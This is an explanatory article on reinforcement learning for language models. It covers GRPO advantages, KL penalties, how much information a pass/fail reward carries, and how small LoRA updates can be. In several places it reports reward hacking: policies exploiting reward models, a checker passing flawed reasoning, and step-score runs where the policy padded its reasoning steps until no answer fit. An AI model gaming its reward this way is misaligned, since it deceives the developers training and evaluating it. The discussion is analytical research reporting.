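# Exploration and KL regularisation in reinforcement learning for language models

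## The training loop, the reward and the reference model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training. They first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, and usually fine-tune it on example responses. They then use reinforcement learning to train it on scores for responses it has generated itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of this method to 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow human preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much-replicated demonstration with its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*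 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company skipped the example responses and rewarded only correct final answers and a required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The policy is the language model under training, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. A rollout is one complete response that the training program samples from the policy and then scores. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning. The target is the reward function, or equivalently the set of responses it scores as correct. The target is unknown to the training program, which receives only scores.

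Those scores are few for the amount of text they grade. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each training step of R1-Zero used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, and that the run lasted 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million rollouts, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in the run), and each was graded for correctness with a single number. Anyone who sets up or judges such a run therefore faces three questions. How much can a model learn from a rollout if a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit? How can the choice of prompts and the variety of sampled responses make rollouts more informative? And what does the customary penalty for drifting away from a reference model contribute?

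### One prompt, once round the loop

In a simplified example, a policy given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" has only four possible responses: 398 with probability 1/2, the correct 408 with probability 1/4, and 418 and 308 with probability 1/8 each. The same arithmetic applies to a real policy, which spreads its probability over an enormous number of responses.

The training program samples a group of eight rollouts. Suppose 398 comes up four times, 408 twice, and the other two answers once each. A checker gives the two correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, here the group's mean reward of 0.25, so a correct rollout gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. The program then raises the log-probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.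 The loop then repeats with a new group sampled from the updated policy.

The probability that a single rollout is correct is the prompt's pass rate p, here 0.25. The group mean is only an estimate of it, since another group of eight might contain no correct answer or five. A related quantity, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

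With p = 0.25 and k = 8, this comes to 0.90, so about one group in ten would contain no correct rollout.

The update rule is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, published it under the name REINFORCE. For a rollout y with reward r, baseline b and learning rate α, the change in the model's parameters θ is

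$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely, and the factor r − b decides how far to go and whether to go forwards or backwards. Williams showed that such updates lie, on average, along the gradient of expected reward. The argument takes two lines, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, works through it in full:

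$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(y) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The last step uses the fact that the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The final expression is an average over the policy's own samples, so we can estimate it by sampling. R does not need to be differentiable, so a program that compares two numbers can serve as the reward. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and in the simplest methods every token receives the same advantage. When a rollout ends in a wrong answer, the update therefore lowers the probability of its sound reasoning steps along with that of the mistake.

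Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the rollout leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. It also reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. The group mean does depend on the rollout, since it includes that rollout's own reward, but this only scales every advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, compared with using the mean of the other rollouts' rewards. With eight rollouts the factor is 7/8, and a small change in the learning rate compensates for it.

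If the toy policy has one adjustable logit (a number that a softmax turns into a probability) per response, a single step on this group with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of 408 from 25% to 30.6%. The most common wrong answer, 398, loses the most probability, falling from 50% to 44.8%, while the two rare wrong answers lose about 0.2 percentage points each.

### GRPO's baseline and the division by the spread

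Taking the baseline from the group is the idea behind Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice trained a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward at each token. GRPO samples more rollouts per prompt instead (64 in the original experiments) and uses their average. It also divides by the group's standard deviation:

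$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For 0/1 rewards with k correct rollouts out of G, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. In the example it is 0.433, and the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58.

Researchers disagree about dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that only subtracts the mean. GRPO also divides by response length, which makes the per-token penalty on a wrong answer smaller the longer the answer is, and Dr. GRPO removes this division too. Lambert points out that dropping the division by the standard deviation reduces the weight of groups with one success in eight, which may come from the hard prompts most worth learning from.

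*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, takes the objection further and holds that under GRPO the nearly decided prompts drown out the contested ones. That is true of single advantages. In a group with seven correct rollouts and one wrong, the lone failure gets −2.65, while an evenly split group has only +1 and −1. It is not true of the update as a whole. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for 0/1 rewards the GRPO update on one prompt equals

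$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and the incorrect rollouts. The update points from the wrong rollouts towards the right ones, and σ multiplies it. Without the division the multiplier is σ². So a 7–1 group gets a multiplier of 0.33 against 0.50 for an even split under GRPO, and 0.11 against 0.25 under Dr. GRPO. The division narrows the gap without reversing it, provided the two groups' gradient differences are of similar length. When all eight rollouts agree, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing under either rule.

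In practice the choice may matter little, at least early in a small run. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the rules on a 1-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% on two random seeds, against 52.6% for a standard run on one seed. The gap between the two Dr. GRPO seeds is about as large as the gap between the methods.

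Most implementations add clipping, a safeguard from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Programs often take several gradient steps on the same batch of rollouts, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore track the ratio of each action's current probability to its probability at sampling time, which starts at 1. For a language model, an action is a token. A token's gradient becomes zero if its advantage is positive and its ratio rises above 1 + ε, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio falls below 1 − ε. Otherwise the ordinary update applies, so the policy can still be corrected when it has moved the wrong way. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0, and the same method with no limit scored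 −0.39. The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, used a much larger value, ε = 10. Clipping starts afresh with every batch, so it doesn't limit how far the policy drifts over a whole run.

### Entropy, KL divergence and the full objective

Two numbers describe where a policy stands. Policy entropy measures how spread out its probabilities are:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log_2\pi(y)$$

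For the toy policy this is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. Four equally likely responses would give 2 bits, and a policy that always gave the same response would have none. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from another distribution, here the reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the base model:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log_2\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

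With the starting policy as the reference model, two later stages of training might look like this:

| Policy | 398 | 408 (correct) | 418 | 308 | Entropy, bits | KL from reference, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Midway | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.70 |

Midway, the two most common answers have swapped probabilities. The pass rate has doubled and the KL divergence is ¼·log₂(½) + ½·log₂(2) = 0.25 bits, but the entropy is unchanged, so the policy is as varied as before. By the late stage, the policy has lost variety too, and 72% of groups of eight would contain only correct answers and provide no training signal. This hardly matters on this prompt, but an early and lasting fall in entropy across all prompts, known as entropy collapse, can leave a run with too few useful comparisons.

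KL divergence is not symmetric. The version above averages over the policy's samples, and most of the literature calls it reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference model's samples, though some papers swap the two names. For the late policy, reverse KL is 1.70 bits and forward KL is 2.75 bits. If the policy put all its probability on 408, reverse KL would be 2 bits, but forward KL would be infinite because the reference model would still produce answers that the policy never gives.

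The full objective that the policy maximises, averaged over prompts, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises divergence from the reference model. Implementations use natural logarithms, so one bit of divergence counts as 0.693. At β = 1 the starting policy scores 0.25, the midway policy 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33 and the late policy 0.96 − 1.18 = −0.22, so the objective favours the midway policy. At β = 0.001, the value in the R1-Zero run, the late policy's penalty is only about 0.001, and it scores highest by a wide margin. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The toy example understates real divergences, because small shifts at each token can add up over a response thousands of tokens long. R1-Zero's training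 program also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so even its small penalty applied only to divergence since the last replacement.

### Where the score comes from

The checker in the example provides one of the two main kinds of reward. A checker can compare a final mathematical answer with a known one or run code against test cases. Where no program can decide whether a response is good, developers use a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response a beats response b is 1/(1 + e^{−(r_a − r_b)}), where r_a and r_b are their scores, so only differences between scores matter. Other language models can replace the annotators. For example,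 DeepSeek built its helpfulness reward from 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier model had judged four times each, with the order shuffled.

Either kind usually gives an outcome reward, which is one score for the whole rollout, given at its end. A process reward scores intermediate steps, so it requires a way to judge unfinished reasoning.

A reward model is an approximation, and it is most reliable on responses like those in its training data. A policy trained towards high scores tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, it used preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

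*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the KL penalty can be dropped when a rule-based checker replaces the reward model. The penalty keeps the policy near responses that the reward model scores accurately, but a checker is just as accurate on unfamiliar responses. Setting the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero also saves the memory and computation that the reference model uses. Lambert reports that many training programs for reasoning now omit the penalty. The argument is sound if the checker rewards what training is meant to achieve, but a thin set of test cases also passes incorrect programs. The argument also addresses only one of the reasons for keeping a policy close to its starting point.

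### The policy generates its own training data

The expectation in the objective above is over responses sampled from π_θ itself, so each update changes the data for the next one. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the examples exist before training starts, so the model's parameters don't affect which texts it trains on, and every token has a known right answer.

*DeepSeekMath* isolated the advantage of sampling from the current model during training. Its experiments fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on sampled responses that had reached the correct answer. One version drew all its samples from the initial model, and the other drew fresh samples from the current model. The two performed about equally early on, while the current model still resembled the initial one. Later, the version with fresh samples scored clearly higher on both benchmarks.

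However, the policy can learn only from the answers it samples, because the checker marks nothing else. A fine-tuning example, by contrast, can show a model an answer it would never have produced. If the toy policy had given 408 a probability of one in a million, only about one group of eight in 125,000 would have contained it. In every other group, all eight rewards would have been zero, so the update would have been exactly zero.

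## How much one rollout can teach

The checker gave the toy policy's eight rollouts two 1s and six 0s, and the resulting update changed every parameter in the policy. A real update changes billions. In both cases, all the new information about the target comes from the scores. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines, is mainly about LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Its discussion section gives a short proof that the update from one rollout carries no more information about the reward function than the advantage does. If the score is only right or wrong and the baseline is fixed, the advantage carries at most one bit.

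### Measuring information about the target

The proof treats the reward function R as random, although the checker is a fixed program. The randomness represents the uncertainty of someone who cannot look inside the checker. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) similarly treats the rules of a whole environment as random because the agent's designer is uncertain about them.

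Suppose an observer has not seen the answer to 17 × 24, cannot multiply, and thinks each of the four answers is as likely to be correct as the policy is to give it. The observer's uncertainty is then the entropy of the starting policy, 1.75 bits. The policy answers 398 and the checker grades it. To the observer, 398 has a probability of 1/2 of being correct, and if it is, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, three candidates remain with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which leaves 1.5 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 bits, so the score removes 1 bit on average. This average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from observing another is their mutual information, written I(X;Y). Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the same quantity for an observer who already knows Z.

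How much this observer learns from a graded rollout depends on which answer the policy gives. Grading 408 removes 0.81 bits of uncertainty on average, and grading either of the rare answers removes 0.54. The average across all the policy's answers, weighted by how often it gives each one, is 0.84 bits per graded rollout.

The proof also requires the data processing inequality. A result computed from a measurement alone cannot contain more information about the thing measured than the measurement does. For example, software can make a blurred photograph of a number plate easier to read, but it cannot recover a digit that left no trace in the photograph.

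### The proof, line by line

For a single rollout the REINFORCE update, leaving out the learning rate, is g = A·s, where A is the advantage and s is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. Statisticians call s the score vector, a name that has nothing to do with the checker's score. Let h be the training history, meaning every earlier prompt, rollout and score, and therefore also the current parameters. Then

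$$\begin{aligned}
I(g;R\mid h) &\le I\big((s,A);R\mid h\big)\\
&= I(s;R\mid h)+I(A;R\mid s,h)\\
&= I(A;R\mid s,h)\\
&\le H(A\mid s,h)\\
&\le H(A\mid h)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from the data processing inequality. The program computes g from s and A, so g cannot contain more information about R than s and A do together. The second line splits that joint information into what s provides and what A adds once s is known. The first of these terms disappears in the third line. The fourth line holds because a quantity cannot provide more information than the uncertainty about its own value, and the fifth because knowing s cannot increase the average uncertainty about A.

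The argument depends on the third line. The program samples a rollout from the current parameters with a random number generator, and runs the checker only after the rollout is complete. Late in training, the policy favours correct answers, so its samples are related to the target, but only through earlier scores, which are part of the history h. Given h, the rollout and its score vector are independent of R.

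In the toy example, with the baseline fixed at 0.25, the information is 0.84 bits. An observer who had not seen the policy's answer would give it a 0.34 probability of being correct, so the entropy of the advantage is 0.93 bits. Both are below 1 bit, the maximum for a quantity with two possible values.

Thinking Machines modelled the argument on an older analysis of optimisation. *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming* (Raginsky and Rakhlin, 2010) studies an algorithm that tries to minimise an unknown function by querying an oracle about it. The paper shows that the algorithm must gather enough information about the function before it can minimise it, and uses the amount of information each reply can carry to derive a lower bound on the number of queries.

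The bound does not depend on the size of the model or the length of the rollout. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) calculates that a pass-or-fail rollout of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per generated token, compared with an estimated 3 bits per token late in pretraining.

### Billions of coordinates, two possible updates

One objection is that the update has as many coordinates as the model has parameters, so it seems far too large to contain only one bit.

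The update from one rollout contains far more than one bit, but at most one bit is about the target. Once the policy has produced a rollout, the program can compute the whole score vector s without running the checker. With a baseline of 0.25, the update is either +0.75s or −0.25s, and the checker's verdict determines which. The remaining detail in the update comes from the current parameters and the random choices made in sampling, neither of which contains anything new about which answers are correct.

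The same reasoning applies to most additions to the basic update. Clipping, division by the group's standard deviation and repeated gradient steps on one batch process the same rollouts and scores, so they add no information about the target. A value model that gives every token its own advantage also adds none if one outcome reward is the only feedback, because its estimates depend only on the history and the response. The KL penalty also leaves the ceiling unchanged, because it compares two policies that the history already determines.

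With a group baseline, each rollout's advantage depends on the other rollouts' scores through the group mean. In a group of eight with 0/1 scores, a single advantage can take 15 values, and its entropy can exceed one bit. The excess is information about the other rollouts' scores, so summing the eight entropies would count the same scores several times. The bound therefore has to apply to the whole group. The eight advantages together are a function of the eight scores, so the group's update can carry at most 8 bits.

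### What a right-or-wrong score carries at each pass rate

A score reaches the full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. For a probability of success p, the entropy is

$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Each logarithm measures the surprise of one outcome, and less likely outcomes are more surprising. The formula weights each surprise by how often that outcome occurs.

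| Pass rate p | Surprise of a success, bits | Surprise of a failure, bits | Average per score, H(p), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 0.125 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

The averages in the table stay the same if the pass and failure rates are swapped. At a pass rate of 0.99 the average is again 0.08 bits, but failures are now the rare, surprising results. A run therefore learns less and less from its prompts as its pass rate on them approaches 1. Raginsky and Rakhlin prove a comparable result for a wide class of convex optimisation methods, where the rate at which the algorithm can reduce its uncertainty about the function falls as the error shrinks.

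Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to groups of eight rollouts in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*. They calculate that a group with one success carries slightly more than half as much information per rollout as an evenly split group. This is one of their reasons for steering groups towards a 50% pass rate.

A success that happens once in a thousand attempts is very instructive, but its rarity keeps the average in the last row of the table low. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and an observer who considers all of them equally likely starts with 9.97 bits of uncertainty. A correct guess removes all of it. A wrong guess rules out one candidate in a thousand, which is worth 0.0014 bits. Over a thousand such problems with one guess at each, the observer can expect one success worth about 10 bits and 999 failures worth about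 1.4 bits in total. Dividing the combined 11.4 bits by a thousand rollouts gives the table's figure of 0.011 bits per rollout.

Update sizes follow the same pattern. If the pass rate is one in a thousand and the baseline is set to it, a success has an advantage of 0.999 and a failure has −0.001. According to *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, most batches at low pass rates bring almost no information, and then a correct answer produces a giant spike in the gradient. The average gain per rollout is therefore low, even though an occasional rollout teaches a lot.

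The essay also compares scores with labels, meaning examples in which the model sees the correct answer. It values a label at log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. At p = 0.001 a label does carry far more information than a score, 10 bits against an average of 0.011. On average, a label always carries at least as much as a score, because anyone who has the correct answer can grade a response without a checker. The essay concludes instead that scores carry more once p exceeds 0.5. At p = 0.9, for instance, its formula gives 0.15 bits for a label, against 0.47 for a score. But the figure of 0.15 applies only when the model's preferred answer is correct. If the model's confidence is well calibrated, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and there the label carries at least 3.3 bits. This brings the label's average to at least 0.47 bits.

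In the bound, p is the probability of success predicted from the history, without knowing the target. People who monitor a run usually use the measured pass rate instead, and the two can differ on a prompt that the run has not tried before. For example, if a policy always answers 398, its pass rate is exactly 0 or 1, and using either value as p makes H(p) zero. But the first score still shows whether 398 is correct, which could give an observer a full bit of information. A policy trained with a group baseline would not learn from that information in this case, because eight identical scores produce no update.

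### Eight scores on one prompt

The joint entropy of a group's scores can be much larger than the information they give about the answer. Zhu and colleagues point out that for G independent rollouts on the same prompt, the joint entropy is G·H(p), which is 6.5 bits for the toy group of eight. But the observer's uncertainty about the answer was only 1.75 bits, so the scores cannot have supplied 6.5 bits about it.

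The discrepancy arises because G·H(p) measures the uncertainty in the scores for someone who has not seen the responses. Even if that person knew that 408 was correct, they could not predict which of the eight rollouts would pass, because they would not know which ones gave 408. The training program already has the responses, so this part of the entropy gives it no new information.

Alternatively, we can fix the eight responses and count the score patterns that are still possible. Suppose that exactly one final answer is correct and that the group contains M different answers. The correct answer may be any one of the M, in which case the rollouts that gave it score 1 and the rest score 0, or it may be none of them, in which case every rollout scores 0. There are M + 1 possible patterns, so the scores carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits. Since M cannot exceed the group size G, this limit grows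 at most logarithmically with G.

| Group size G | G·H(p) at p = 0.5, bits | G·H(p) at p = 0.25, bits | log₂(G + 1), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 16 (R1-Zero) | 16 | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| 64 (*DeepSeekMath*) | 64 | 51.9 | 6.0 |

Repeated answers further reduce the maximum information the scores can carry. The toy group contained only four different answers. These were the only candidates, so the scores identified the correct one and provided exactly the 1.75 bits that were missing. If all eight rollouts had given the same answer, the scores could have carried at most 1 bit, and the update would have carried none. This is one reason varied rollouts are valuable.

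Even log₂(M + 1) often overestimates the information, because it assumes that all the patterns are about equally likely. When the observer has a thousand equally likely examination answers, eight different guesses will almost certainly all fail. Their scores provide 0.09 bits on average, which is eight times as much as a single guess provides but far below the maximum of 3.2.

The logarithmic count applies only when there is a single correct answer. When a checker runs eight different programs against tests, any number of them may pass, so all 256 patterns of scores are possible and the ceiling is again 8 bits. The group would reach that ceiling only if each program had an even chance of passing, independent of the others. Eight attempts by one model at the same function tend to share mistakes, so the true figure is probably between the two counts.

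### Where the one-bit limit fails

The score vector is no longer independent of the target when the model can consult the target before the rollout ends. A coding agent may run a test suite halfway through and read an error message such as "expected 408, got 398". What it writes next depends on that message, and so does the score vector. The term I(s;R|h), which was zero in the third line of the proof, is then positive, and the ceiling becomes that term plus the entropy of the advantage.

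It is less clear how much of this extra information a policy gradient can use. Training programs commonly leave the text of tool outputs out of the loss, so the policy doesn't learn to predict that text, only to repeat or avoid what it wrote after reading it. Still, the one-bit limit does not strictly hold for agents whose context contains tool outputs, such as the software-engineering agents that Zhu and colleagues trained. The formula for the entropy of the score is still correct for these agents, but it doesn't account for everything the rollout might reveal.

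The one-bit figure also depends on the reward being coarse. If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy is at most log₂B. A reward equal to the fraction of ten tests passed has 11 levels and a ceiling of 3.5 bits, while ten separate verdicts could carry up to 10 bits. In the Thinking Machines proof, B is the number of values the advantage can take, and a larger batch does not raise the ceiling per rollout. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) instead describes B as the batch size, which would imply that larger batches do raise it.

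A reward model returns a finely graded number, so training on human preferences is not subject to the one-bit limit either. Oxford AIGI notes that a 32-bit reward would have a theoretical ceiling of 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. A finer scale helps only to the extent that its extra digits are reliable, as an example from Raginsky and Rakhlin illustrates. An algorithm has to find the minimum of ½(x − θ)², where θ is an unknown number between 0 and 1, and can query the function's value and slope at any point. If the replies are exact, one query at x = 0 is enough, because the slope there is −θ. If the replies contain random noise with variance σ², the number of queries needed to reach an expected error of ε grows in proportion to σ²/ε.

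The proof does not cover methods that learn from more than the reward. Thinking Machines gives the example of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent builds a model of the world by learning to predict what it will observe, and cautions that the one-bit claim may apply only to policy gradient methods. The essay on Patel's website makes the same point with an entrepreneur who starts a second company, since very little of what she learned from her first came from whether it succeeded. Process rewards and other richer signals also give a training program more than one number to work with.

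Unreliable grading, by contrast, reduces how much a score can teach. If the grader is deterministic, the fourth line of the proof is an equality, and all the remaining uncertainty about the score is uncertainty about the target. If the grader is partly random, some of the score's entropy is noise. A grader that reverses 10% of its verdicts at random provides at most 0.53 bits per score, even when passes and failures are equally common.

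A checker's mistakes can also be consistent. *ContextRL* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, points out that a checker that compares only final answers will pass a response that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. If half of all rollouts pass and a fifth of those have invalid reasoning, the score still carries 1 bit of information about what the checker rewards, but only 0.61 bits about whether a rollout is both correct and soundly reasoned.

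### Information received and behaviour changed

A run can provide far less new information about the target than the bound allows. Thinking Machines gives the extreme case of a policy that never earns a reward. The entropy of its advantages is zero, however many rollouts it produces.

Information can also arrive in a form the policy cannot use. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) distinguishes delivered information from usable information and measures the gap between them in calls to a verifier. Mutual information does not capture this difference because it leaves out the effort needed to draw a conclusion. The question "What is 17 × 24?" determines its answer, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the checker, and the observer in the toy example gained 1.75 bits only because it could not multiply.

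A single score also does not show why a rollout failed. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that rollouts often fail for trivial reasons, such as one incorrect tool call or a final answer without the required box around it. These rollouts get the same 0 as rollouts with a mistake in the mathematics, and only comparison with other rollouts can separate the two causes.

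In another respect, the bound is less restrictive than it sounds, because a policy can keep changing after it stops receiving new information. The toy group's scores identified 408 as the correct answer, so an observer who kept the full record had nothing more to learn about that prompt, but the policy had only moved from 25% to 30.6%. Later groups gave the observer zero bits about the target, yet they could move the policy from there to 96%.

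## What so few bits can change in a model

Adding up the limits on the information from each rollout gives a limit for the whole run. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 32 rollouts for each. At one bit per rollout, the scores contained at most about 320,000 bits about the target, or 40 kilobytes. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could provide at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte.

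Even these totals are probably too high. If every problem has exactly one correct answer, a group of 32 rollouts can supply at most log₂33, or 5.0 bits, and the ceiling for the MATH run falls to about 50,000 bits. For R1-Zero's 332,800 groups of 16, the ceiling falls to about 1.4 million bits.

A list of 10,000 arbitrary ten-digit phone numbers contains 332,000 bits, so a run the size of the MATH experiment could not teach a model that list even if every score provided a full bit. In practice the scores would provide almost no information, because nearly every guess at a phone number is wrong. But choosing one of a million equally plausible approaches to a problem takes only 20 bits, so a few bits can change a model's behaviour a lot if it can already do most of the task.

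### How small an update can be

If a run delivers so little information, a small part of the model should be able to hold it. LoRA can test this because it trains an addition to the model whose size is adjustable. The addition to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, and the rank is their width. At rank 1, the addition to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 8,192 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the rank-1 additions come to 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the additions could hold 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the higher ceiling for the MATH run.

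Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and GSM8K, trying a range of learning rates for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best rank-1 LoRA runs matched the best full fine-tuning runs, within the noise. Qwen3-8B-Base also progressed almost identically with small adapters, large adapters and full fine-tuning on DeepMath, a larger and harder problem set. In supervised training, however, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first but fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, as expected if they had run out of capacity. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could also reproduce R1-Zero, but did not test this. On a smaller scale, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026), in *Tina*, used LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that competes with leading models trained by reinforcement learning.

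Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, first finds the main directions in which each weight matrix already acts. It then trains only a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices convert into changes along those directions. All the model's weight matrices can share one list, so an update can be as small as a single parameter.

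An update of 13 parameters at 16 bits each takes up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. With an update of this size, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, and supervised training brought it to 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Morris and colleagues conclude that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

The reinforcement learning run went through 7,500 problems three times with four rollouts each, so its 90,000 scores contained at most 90,000 bits. The trained model differs from the original only by the 208-bit update, so it can't have retained more than 208 bits from those scores. The team also picked the best of seven learning rates, which adds less than 3 bits.

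It is less clear how much training the 13 parameters improved GSM8K scores. The paper's text gives the untrained model's accuracy as 76%, but its main results table gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for a smaller model. From 88.2%, the gain is only about 3 points. A second set of runs, which trained on the hardest MATH problems, shows larger gains. The table below gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

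| Model | Untrained | Smallest update tested | A few hundred parameters | About 100,000 parameters | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% (16) | 46.1% (504) | 46.9% (129,024) | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% (13) | 54.4% (392) | 54.6% (100,352) | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2% | 43.7% (196) | 52.8% (392) | 55.0% (100,352) | 59.5% |

For the 7B Instruct model, training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. For the Math model, training 196 parameters produced less than a third of it. The first and last columns come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so small differences between those columns and the others mean little.

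The update size needed also depends on the model family. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also suggest that a tiny update may work by changing the model's style, such as by making its answers longer, while the knowledge needed to solve the problems is already in the frozen weights. All their experiments are on mathematics, so they don't show whether a 26-byte update would help as much in another field.

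### Whether information sets the size

If the amount of information in a reward determines how large an update must be, more informative rewards should require larger updates. Gernitis tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a student report for a 2026 Stanford course. The runs used one score per answer, one score per reasoning step, or a larger model's score for each token. For each type of reward, Gernitis compared five LoRA ranks with full fine-tuning, using three random seeds.

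A rank-1 adapter was enough in every case. With one score per answer, it reached 55.0% on MATH, against 55.3% for full fine-tuning. With one score per token, it reached 42.7%, against 42.0%. The runs with step scores peaked at similar levels for all ranks and then collapsed to zero, because the policy learned to add reasoning steps until it ran out of space for an answer. Gernitis concludes that optimisation dynamics, rather than the information in the reward, determine how large an adapter must be.

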